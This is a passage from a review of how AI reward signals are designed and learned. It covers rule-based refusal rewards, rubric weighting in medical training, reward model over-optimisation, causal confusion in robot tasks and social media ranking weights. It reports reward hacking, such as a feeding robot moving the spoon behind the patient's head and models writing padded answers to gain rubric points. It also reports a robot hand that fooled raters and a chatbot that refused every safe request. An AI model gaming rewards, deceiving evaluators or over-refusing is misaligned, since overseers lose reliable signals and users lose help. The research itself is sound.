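Most of the features φ are propositions, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user's request". A language model acting as grader estimates the probability that each proposition is true. Five other features are the probabilities that the response belongs to broad classes, from "ideal" to "contains disallowed content". There are 18 to 23 features in all, depending on whether the chatbot should comply, refuse firmly or decline with sympathy.

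People wrote the rules that rank responses, and an algorithm found weights that reproduce the ranking. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a language model wrote four responses of known quality. If the prompt called for a refusal, these might be one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one that gave the user the forbidden material. The algorithm then minimised the hinge loss:

loss = average of max(0, 1 + R(worse response) − R(better response))

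A pair of responses adds nothing to the loss once the better one scores at least 1 higher. Suppose the helpfulness model gives an ideal refusal 0.5, a judgemental refusal 0.7 and a harmful answer 2.0, the reverse of the correct order. A penalty of 1.2 for judgemental language lowers the second score to −0.5, and a penalty of 3.5 for disallowed content lowers the third to −1.5. The responses are now in the correct order, each 1 above the next, so no pair adds to the loss.

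The weights therefore depend on the reward model they correct. If that model changes, refitting the weights takes only a few minutes on a laptop. However, the comparisons come from written rules, so the fitted weights reflect the designers' policy rather than anyone's independent preferences. The only human labels used in this part of the process were for 518 responses, which the researchers marked by hand to tune the grader's instructions.

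Mu and colleagues compared this with the standard approach, in which annotators rated responses under detailed guidelines and the ratings became additional training data for the reward model. Researchers on the team judged the resulting chatbots on 353 prompts without knowing which one produced each response.

| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests answered | Combined score (F1) |
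|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The rules clearly beat the human ratings on the combined score, which is the harmonic mean of the other two columns. The rules' lead over helpfulness data alone could be due to chance. The human judges knew OpenAI's policy well and applied it, so the test measured compliance with that policy and not how users felt about the responses.

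The first chatbot trained on the human ratings had done even worse, refusing every safe request in the evaluation. Only a third of the safe prompts in the training data had an example of a refusal with a low rating, so the reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The researchers had to add more examples of low-rated refusals by hand. With a written rule, the reward penalises a needless refusal whenever one appears in training.

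An appendix compares hand-set weights with the fitted ones. The hand-set weights covered only the five classes and decreased in even steps from 1 for an ideal response to −1 for disallowed content. A second version multiplied these weights by ten.

| Weights | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests answered | Refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
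| Hand-set | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Hand-set, times ten | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |

The first two column headings appear to be swapped in the published table, which contradicts the paper's text as printed. In the order given here, the hand-set weights made the chatbot safer but more likely to refuse safe requests. The combined scores (94.1%, 93.1% and 92.9%) are too close to separate the chatbots, so the main difference is in the style of refusals. The grading was also less independent than in the human evaluation, because an automatic grader scored the chatbots on the same propositions used in training.

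Multiplying the hand-set weights by ten raised the share of well-phrased refusals from 3% to 68%. The scale of the reward model's score stayed the same, so the rules counted ten times as much relative to it. Anyone who adds hand-set terms to a learned reward also has to set this ratio correctly.

### A rubric with two sets of weights

Many requests have no single correct answer and need more than a rule about refusals. A rubric is a checklist of criteria for such a request, and a language model judges whether a response meets each one. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models using rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions. Other language models wrote the rubrics, using a reference answer to each question.

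With explicit aggregation, the reward is a weighted sum divided by the total weight:

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. With implicit aggregation, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives the response a single rating from 1 to 10. Nobody then has to set a number for each criterion, but nobody can look up how the judge weighed them either.

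One published rubric concerns a 65 kg patient with dangerously acidic blood. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq) of sodium bicarbonate, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq over the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. Suppose answer A recommends the safe dose and explains why but doesn't show the calculation, while answer B calculates correctly but recommends the full 780 mEq with no warning.

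| Criterion | Weight in the rubric | Weight in training | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 5 | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 5 | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Explains why the dose is partial | 4 | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Shows the calculation | 3 | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Uses the patient's data | 3 | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Interprets the base deficit, a measure of acidity | 2 | 0.3 | yes | yes |
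| Pitfall: gives the full dose without a warning | −1 | 0.9 if avoided | avoided | present |
| **Total at the rubric's weights** | | | **11** | **12** |
| **Total at the training weights** | | | **2.9** | **2.7** |

Under the rubric's weights, answer B, which gives the dangerous dose, beats answer A by 12 to 11. Raising the weight on the safe dose from 5 to 7 would make A win by 13 to 12, but the instructions for writing rubrics capped weights at 5. The instructions also defined an essential criterion as one without which a response is invalid, and a weighted sum can't express that. B loses only five points for the dangerous dose and gains more than that by showing its work.

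For training, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the rubric's numbers with one hand-set weight per category. With these weights, A beats B by 2.9 to 2.7 because it earns 0.9 for avoiding the pitfall. If that weight were 0.6, B would win again.

### Fixed, generated and missing weights

A single weight can decide between two answers, but it may matter much less when training averages over thousands of rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues tested this by removing parts of their rubrics. They trained a model on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and evaluated it on 1,000 others.

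| Rubric used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| All criteria, with importance labels | 37.2% |
| All criteria, without importance labels | 38.8% |
| No pitfalls | 37.2% |
| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |

The model scored 1.6 points higher without the labels that express the weights, but this difference is small and reported without an error margin. Leaving out criteria lowered its score. In the main experiments, a fixed list of four general criteria for every prompt, such as being concise, also did worse than rubrics written for each question. The choice of criteria therefore mattered more than their weights.

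Implicit aggregation gave the best overall results in the main experiments. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weighted sums as easier to control but sometimes brittle. The same small language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored responses in both training and testing, which may have favoured policies that had learned what it tends to score highly. None of the comparison methods used a reward model trained on preferences.

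A language model can also choose the weights for each task. *RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety training for AI agents, compared weights generated this way with a single hand-set list for all tasks, using three language models. The hand-set weights gave safety scores 0.1 to 3.0 percentage points higher, and usefulness scores differed by at most 1 point in either direction. The researchers kept the hand-set weights because they were simpler and worked at least as well. The generated weights came from a language model's judgment of each task rather than from people's preferences.

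Weights can also change during training. *MetaRubric* (2026) gives each criterion a base weight according to its severity, from "nice to have" to "contraindication", and multiplies it by exp(τ). After each stage, the algorithm adjusts τ for groups of similar criteria, increasing it for those the policy keeps failing. With τ = 0.5, a base weight of 3 becomes about 4.9. This is meant to focus training on what the policy hasn't yet learned while limiting how far the rubric's priorities can shift. The extra weight is therefore a form of reward shaping based on the policy's mistakes, not on new information about what people want.

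### Easy points for a bad answer

The answer with the dangerous dose scored higher because several easier successes made up for one serious failure. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that training on weighted sums can push a model towards such answers. The researchers trained two sizes of the language model Qwen3 on medical rubrics, with three runs of each method, and scored the results for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the share of points earned on HealthBench's criteria for each example, the kind of score that studies of rubric rewards usually report. Appropriateness is measured with separate criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer clearly tells someone to seek emergency care.

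| Smaller model (4 billion parameters) | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before rubric training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. The trained model wrote four times as much. When told only that a baby had a fever, it wrote more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case.

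Cutting answer length by 42% didn't change appropriateness, so long answers weren't the whole problem. The researchers also report that changing the weights didn't prevent the collapse. A weighted sum gives each criterion a fixed reward regardless of difficulty, so the policy gains most easily from the simplest ones. If a rubric gives the emergency decision 5 points and 29 other items 1 point each, meeting any five of those items makes up for missing the decision. The decision would need a weight above 29 to outweigh all the others combined.

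The researchers could see this incentive before any training by editing answers to 300 medical cases and measuring how the reward changed. Knox and colleagues similarly checked driving rewards by comparing pairs of trips.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria | Grouped, with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Adds a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
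| Leaves out the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Merely rewording an answer changed each reward by about 1 point, so under the weighted sum, leaving out the key advice cost practically nothing.

Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If the criteria succeed or fail independently, the benefit of improving on one criterion is proportional to the group's weight times the chance that the answer meets all the others in the group. Meeting one easy criterion in a group that otherwise fails therefore adds almost nothing to the reward.

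Grouping alone wouldn't fix the bicarbonate example. Suppose the three criteria about safe treatment form one group with a combined weight of 10, and the four about the calculation form another with a combined weight of 13. Answer A gets credit for the first group and B for the second, so B still wins. ProRubric also gives each group a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's credit. If the calculation group fails whenever an answer recommends the full dose at once, B scores zero and A wins.

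The grouped rubrics with failure clauses recovered only part of the loss, and appropriateness stayed well below its level before training. Asking the judge for one overall score on the original checklist, as in implicit aggregation, recovered nearly 40% of the loss, about as much as ProRubric. This fits the earlier result that implicit aggregation did best.

Language models gave all these scores. The main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, came from a different family than the model that supplied the training reward. It applied criteria written by physicians, but no physician read the answers. The researchers also had two models compare pairs of answers without a rubric. The table shows how often each model preferred the answer produced before training on the weighted sum.

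| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges rated medical answers worse after training and writing better. The writing results show that weighted sums don't fail in every domain. In science the judges disagreed almost completely, so using only one of them would have led to a confident conclusion that the other contradicts.

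These findings cast some doubt on the gains that Gunjal and colleagues reported, because a HealthBench score based on coverage can rise while the advice gets worse. They also complicate the claim in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) that rubric rewards are less prone to over-optimisation than reward models that give one overall score. That paper usefully distinguishes the weights on the criteria from the rule for combining them, and notes that any source of weights can go with any rule. Learning better weights from preferences would therefore not fix the problem with sums. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) changes the combining rule in another way, by adjusting each criterion's score for the other criteria it depends on.

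### Rubrics fitted to preferences

Some researchers use people's comparisons to learn the rubric itself. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a language model to write rubrics for emotional support conversations, including the weights. Given a pair of responses and a record of which was preferred, the rubric writer earns

reward = Σ wₖ × average of tanh((s⁺ − s⁻)/τ)

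where wₖ is the weight on dimension k of the rubric, s⁺ and s⁻ are the judge's scores for the preferred and rejected responses on one criterion, and the average covers the criteria in that dimension. Soft-TAC uses the same function, tanh, to measure agreement with a preference. A separate reward encourages the right order of importance among the dimensions without specifying exact weights.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains both the rubric writer and the judge on preference pairs. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) trains them in turn. First, with the rubric writer fixed, the judge is rewarded for scores that rank the two responses as people did. Then, with the judge fixed, the writer is rewarded for short rubrics that help the judge reproduce that ranking. People can still read the learned reward, but its criteria can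 only reflect preferences that show up in the comparisons.

A rubric may not need training on preferences. *Open Rubric System* (2026) compared an untrained judge that uses rubrics with Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs. Both were built on the same 8-billion-parameter language model, and the paper measured how often each picked the better of two responses.

| Benchmark | Lead of the rubric judge (percentage points) |
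|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 16.1 |
| RM-Bench | 9.8 |
| Average of all four benchmarks | 5.0 |

An average lead of 5.0 over four benchmarks means the rubric judge must have been about 3 points behind, on average, on the other two. The comparison also measures only how well each system judges finished responses. ROUGE agreed less with people when a better policy wrote the summaries, and a rubric judge that does well on a fixed benchmark could likewise do worse on responses from a policy trained to maximize its scores.

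Rubrics can make a reward model less accurate, as *C2* (2026) found when a model trained to reason about preferences used rubrics it had written itself. The researchers therefore trained with both helpful and misleading rubrics. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model averaged 78.5% accuracy, matching a reward model that used rubrics from a language model four times its size.

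## Experiments in which learned rewards fail

A reward model can reproduce people's recorded choices almost perfectly and still train a bad policy, because training favours whatever behaviour the model scores highly, including behaviour unlike any that people compared.

### Higher scores and worse answers

Stiennon and colleagues had seen over-optimisation in their summariser, but tracing it in detail would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of the labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and tracked the gold score throughout.

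They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks one. In both cases they measured how far the policy had drifted by its KL divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over the responses it produces. Stiennon's penalty is proportional to the same quantity. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

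best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

A larger α means faster improvement at the start, and a larger β means that the proxy's errors cancel the improvement sooner. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, with a gain of 1.25. Reaching that peak means picking the best of about 1,400 responses. Picking the best of 60,000 raises d to about 3.2 and lowers the gain to 1.16, even though the proxy scores the chosen responses higher. Halving β would double both the peak's distance and its gain.

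Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons gave a clear improvement that four passes over the same comparisons did not.

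Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents often did more damage with a flawed reward. Gao and colleagues didn't find this pattern. Their policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than the one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same drift. They compared only two sizes, though, and warn that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a proxy.

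Noise in the proxy explains part of the gap between its score and the gold score. A policy that selects for high scores partly selects for errors that happen to raise the score, so if the noise varies as much as the true quality does, only half of any predicted improvement is real. But with well-behaved noise, the true quality would still keep rising, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length and continues to do so after the answers have become far too long.

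The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that length bias is common in practice because people often prefer longer responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. Gao's reinforcement learning curve fitted these methods too. Correcting for length did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

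Designed rewards have the same weakness, as Pan's Riverraid proxy and the summaries chosen by ROUGE showed. But unlike a flawed formula, a learned reward can become more accurate with more comparisons, without anyone working out what was wrong with it.

### Limits on drift, fresh comparisons and ensembles

The most common remedy is to limit how far the policy drifts. Gao and colleagues tested this by adding a KL penalty to some reinforcement learning runs. At any level of drift, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. If the result holds generally, a designer still has to know how much drift to allow.

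Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the stopping point depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, M comparisons and a drift limit of K allow an average gain of at most

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is how widely the quality of responses varies and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The first term in the minimum limits what a policy can gain by drifting. The second reflects how little the data can reveal. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the model assumes that they give no information about any other response. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. If quality follows a bell curve, the expected quality of the best of m responses grows only as √(2 log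 m).

With p = 0.01, for example, 10,000 comparisons support a drift of about 5.3 and a gain of at most 3.3σ. A million comparisons support a drift of 9.9 and a gain of at most 4.5σ, so a hundred times as much data raises the maximum gain by only 37%. Drifting further than the data supports does not raise this maximum and risks over-optimisation, so Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the drift limit with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

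The assumption that each response's quality is independent of every other's is unrealistic, since reward models are useful because they generalise. But the square-root-logarithmic law still explained 97–99% of the variation in experiments where a reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from the labels.

Another remedy is to collect fresh comparisons as the policy changes. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same total drift into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, would add βd log k to the gold score. This would undo some of the damage that β represents, but not the damage from noise, which lowers α.

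Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a small language model with 410 million parameters, again using a larger reward model as the rater. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but for most methods the improvements faded after the third round, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every method. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than the other approaches.

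The starting point for each round of policy training also mattered. Restarting from the original policy was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies carried over from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. New comparisons can therefore correct the reward model without correcting the bad behaviour the policy has already learned.

Separately trained reward models tend to give similar scores to familiar responses and different scores to strange ones, and ensembles make use of this. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed training on several models' scores at once. Wolf and colleagues describe the benefit of ensembles in that work as limited, but promising when combined with conservative optimisation. They therefore tested the lowest score in the ensemble as well as the average. With the lowest score, a response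 earns a high reward only if every model scores it highly. This does not protect against an error that all the models share, such as scoring long answers too highly because they were trained on the same raters' judgements.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes making small, repeated updates to the reward model using information from inside the policy, and claims this makes training more robust. But the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) still finds over-optimisation across training methods and model sizes.

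The experiments by Gao, Aouad and Wolf all use a large reward model as the ground truth. They measure how closely a proxy matches its rater, and leave out any difference between the rater's labels and what people want.

### The spoon behind the patient's head

Reward models can also learn the wrong reason for people's choices. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained neural reward models for several simulated tasks, using 52,326 comparisons per task. A program made the comparisons using each task's designed reward, which served as the true reward. The table shows how often the reward models predicted new comparisons correctly and how often the resulting policies succeeded.

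| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

If there are no ties, 97.6% agreement corresponds to a TAC of about 0.95. A high TAC on a fixed set of trajectories therefore doesn't guarantee a good policy. The learned rewards gave the failed policies higher returns than the successful ones, so poor reinforcement learning didn't cause the failures. In the feeding task, for example, the learned reward gave the policy trained on it a return of 277 and the successful policy 124.

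The feeding robot failed because its reward model learned to favour a lower signed position for the spoon instead of a shorter distance to the patient's mouth. Suppose the mouth is at 0, a point 10 cm in front of it is at +10, and a point 10 cm behind it is at −10. In nearly all the training runs, the spoon approached from the front, where position and distance are equal, so lowering one also lowered the other. The robot therefore gained reward by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

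The reaching arm folded up and spun because the reward model gave joint speed a small positive weight. Joint speed had been weakly correlated with high reward in the training runs. The weight had little effect until the policy learned to spin the arm far faster than any arm in the training data.

Tien and colleagues produced the training runs by mixing random actions into a competent policy's behaviour. The runs therefore included good and clumsy behaviour, but no skilful pursuit of the wrong goal. Occasional labelling errors made the policies much worse, while the reward models' accuracy on new comparisons stayed high. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5%, so a designer can't rely on this accuracy to choose between them.

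The researchers tried several remedies:

- **Fewer irrelevant inputs.** The reaching policy improved almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs they removed, such as joint speeds. This didn't help the feeding robot, whose misleading input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, was one that the task needed.
- **Information about everything that matters.** In a separate feeding experiment, the policy succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model had information about the food, and 4% when it didn't. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food.
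- **A readable feature.** Scratching requires contact in the right place, movement between contacts and limited force. The reward model never learned this combination, even with all the necessary measurements and no irrelevant ones. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added one input that recorded whether the robot had scratched.
- **A penalty for drift.** Penalising the policy for leaving the training data made matters worse, because the network that estimated the drift gave the policy something else to exploit.
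- **Fresh comparisons.** In a preliminary test, the researchers added comparisons of ten new runs in each of 50 rounds. The policies still did poorly.

The last result conflicts with Christiano and colleagues' finding that fresh comparisons are essential, but one preliminary test is not enough to overturn that finding. More data did correct the learned reward for Half-Cheetah, a running robot whose true reward depends almost entirely on its speed. Misidentification is therefore more of a danger when the reward combines several things.

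Tien and colleagues also tried Lunar Lander. Their neural reward model correctly predicted 94% of new comparisons, but a policy trained on it had an average true return of −747, compared with 179 for a policy trained on the true reward. Muslimani and colleagues fitted eight weights to only 148 comparisons, and at least half of the resulting landers reached the pad. The comparison is rough because the studies used different raters and measures of success, but it suggests that a short list of suitable features can help more than thousands of extra labels.

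Designers also reward the wrong correlate, as Popov's team did when they rewarded the height of the brick. But that mistake was easy to see in a short formula. Tien and colleagues had to calculate how the network's output responded to each input before they could see why the arm was spinning.

### The hand in front of the camera

Raters can also misjudge what they are watching, as when a robot hand hovered in front of a ball and only appeared to grasp it. OpenAI described this as tricking the evaluators, but the agent did not have to plan to deceive them. Reinforcement learning favoured whatever behaviour raters approved of, and from that camera angle a false grasp got as much approval as a real one.

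A reward model that predicted these raters perfectly would still reward the false grasp. A larger model, more labels or an ensemble wouldn't help, because the labels are wrong. New comparisons could reinforce the mistake, since the raters would approve of each new clip for the same reason. Gao and colleagues cite this robot as an example of a problem their experiments don't cover. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) shows more generally that when raters see only part of what happens, training can favour behaviour that they overrate.

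A designed reward in the same simulation could have avoided the illusion by checking whether the fingers were touching the ball. On a physical robot, that reward would depend on sensors, which also have blind spots. Adding lines that made depth easier to judge fixed the problem by giving the raters better information. OpenAI reported the failure and the fix as a single case, without figures, so it doesn't show how often raters are fooled.

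### Choices that don't follow the assumed model

A learned reward can be wrong even if the rater sees everything and makes no mistakes. Most algorithms assume that people choose between clips by adding up the rewards in each one (the partial return), so they can learn the wrong reward from someone who judges by regret (how far each clip falls short of the best possible behavior).

Knox and colleagues had responded to this problem by changing the assumed model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people choose. They used a delivery game like the one in that earlier work, in which a car loses points for moving and earns 50 for reaching its destination, and tested three kinds of intervention:

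- **Showing the numbers.** People saw each clip's partial return or regret while they compared clips. This is only a proof of concept, since the display requires the true reward.
- **Training.** People learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised using it. Some then compared clips from the same game and others from a new one with different rewards.
- **Changing the question.** Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", people were asked which path had better immediate outcomes (for partial return) or reflected better decision-making (for regret).

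The researchers also tried new questions in a version of the game with tunnels that sent the car to random places. This randomness means that regret can differ from another measure, the change in expected return, which credits a clip for where the car ends up. For example, entering a tunnel when the car is already close to the destination is a poor decision, but the car may come out even closer. The change in expected return then gives the clip credit for the lucky outcome, even though regret still penalizes it for the decision.

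The table shows whether each group's choices fitted the intended model better than a control group's, and whether rewards learned from its choices led to near-optimal driving more often.

| Intervention | Intended model | People (intervention / control) | Closer to the model? | Better learned rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers shown | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Numbers shown | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
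| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No, worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No real change | Yes |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |
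| New question, with chance | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |
| New question, with chance | Regret | 10 / 10 | No clear change | Mixed |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that all the training produced better learned rewards, but their results include an exception. People taught to use partial return in the same game followed that model more closely, yet the rewards fitted to their choices did worse. The researchers attribute this to a limit of partial return, which can't always identify the right reward however faithfully people follow it. Training people to follow a model therefore helps only if the model can recover what they want.

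Regret is harder to calculate than partial return. People who learned it and then had to learn a new game reported more trouble concentrating, which may be why their choices didn't change. But in that experiment, the regret model already fit the untrained people's choices better than the partial return model fit the trained group's. For tasks like these, it may be easier to adopt the regret model than to teach people to ignore where a clip is heading.

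The groups were small, and many participants failed the checks on attention and understanding. The researchers discarded data from 33 of 60 people in the experiment on questions and 19 of 49 in the training experiment. In the training experiment, they excluded nine of 19 people in the control group but only one of 11 in the group trained on regret, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that the interventions did more than teach people the game's rewards. They judged the improvement in learned rewards from graphs, without a significance test.

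### Whether this shapes the person to suit the algorithm

People are asked for comparisons to find out what they want, and telling them how to choose could defeat that purpose. A passenger who learns to judge a trip only by its immediate outcomes may stop reporting that the driver seemed reckless. The algorithm would then learn less about what the passenger wants, even though it fit the answers better.

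Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues answer that they leave the person's underlying reward unchanged and alter only how the person turns it into a choice. A passenger who hates hard braking, for example, should still hate it after learning to count how often it happens in a clip. They also argue that the way a question is asked always has some influence, as in a survey, and cite studies in which people changed their answers because they believed they were training an AI system.

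The reply is reasonable for a task with an agreed score, but the experiments can't confirm it for people's own tastes. All the participants learned the game's point values before they compared any clips, so they were applying a reward the researchers had given them. A test of the claim would need to use people with their own preferences and compare their approval of the final behaviour with and without the training.

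A designed reward avoids this failure because nobody infers it from choices. Designers still have to translate what they want into numbers, and the experts in the Hungry Thirsty study often did that badly because they judged one state at a time. The interventions might also help with language models, though mainly in tasks with many steps, because the competing models of choice usually make the same predictions for a single response.

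Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest asking people about both outcomes and decisions. In a lottery, answers about outcomes would show that winning is better than losing, and answers about decisions that buying the ticket was a mistake. Together, the answers could provide information that regret alone leaves out when the odds change, but the researchers leave this to future work.

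## Deployed systems whose incentives were weighted by hand or learned

Social media companies set weights that affect what millions of people see, and those people arrive with preferences of their own. When someone opens a feed, the platform predicts how likely that person is to like, share or reply to each candidate post. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ wᵢ × Pr(action i)

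Posts with the highest scores go to the top. Machine learning models estimate the probabilities from users' past behaviour, but engineers choose the weights.

The weights in these ranking scores set trade-offs just as reward weights do, but platforms don't always use the scores in reinforcement learning. A platform can sort posts by score without training any agent.

### Facebook's emoji reactions

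From 2017, Facebook's ranking formula counted each of its five emoji reactions (love, haha, wow, sad and angry) as five likes, Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. Facebook reasoned that people use emoji less often than likes, so an emoji is a stronger sign of interest. But the formula gave love and anger the same weight, so it treated an angry reaction as a sign that the reader wanted more such posts. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* cites a warning from a Facebook employee that the change could fill feeds with controversial posts and let in spam, abuse and clickbait.

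Facebook's research in 2018 found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Lowering the weight on angry reactions limited the spread of such posts. Surveys also showed that users disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. By October 2021 Facebook had reduced the weight to zero.

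The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to the Post's framing because people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" did far more to promote posts overall. That is a fair point about the feed as a whole, but it doesn't address the posts that mainly made people angry. Each of those still gained five points per reaction, regardless of how many "love" reactions other posts received.

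Another, much more extreme Facebook weight could favour live video over other posts by a factor of up to 600. Facebook capped the factor at 60 after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Scores also had no upper limit, so at least one penalty made little difference to the most popular posts, much like the collision penalty in the CARLA driving reward.

### X's published weights

Twitter, now X, released its formula for ranking posts in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute called this the first time a major platform had published one. Social Media Today reported weights of 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply, and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with. In August 2026 X published much more code, with new weights. It kept some systems private, including those that use its language model Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules, according to Business Standard's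 *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

X keeps adjusting the weights. The most recent values come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Peter Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, so they are less certain than the August values.

| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 | Weight, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 | 20 |
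| Replying to an original post by a mutual follow | 20 | 20 |
| Sending the post in a direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 | 4 |
| Liking | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Blocking | −31 | −31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Muting | −59 | −58.8 |
| Reporting | −234 | −234 |

X raised the penalty for "not interested", as Mick tells his readers, and it is now larger relative to the weight of a reply or a copied link. But X raised the weight on likes by a larger proportion, so the penalty fell from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times. X didn't change the penalty for a report, so it also fell relative to a like, from 468 times the weight to about 331 times.

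*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about the August code, explains that the weights multiply the chance that a particular viewer will do something, not the number of people who have done it. Many people were therefore wrong to conclude from the figure of 468 that one report cancels 468 likes. A one-in-10,000 chance of a report lowers a post's score by 0.023, about as much as a 5% chance of a like raises it. According to comments in the code, the weights also allow for how common each action is, since a rare action needs a large weight to matter at all. The list therefore doesn't directly show X's priorities.

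After computing the sum, X applies several more hand-set numbers. For example, it multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, and the score of an author's second post in the same feed by 0.625.

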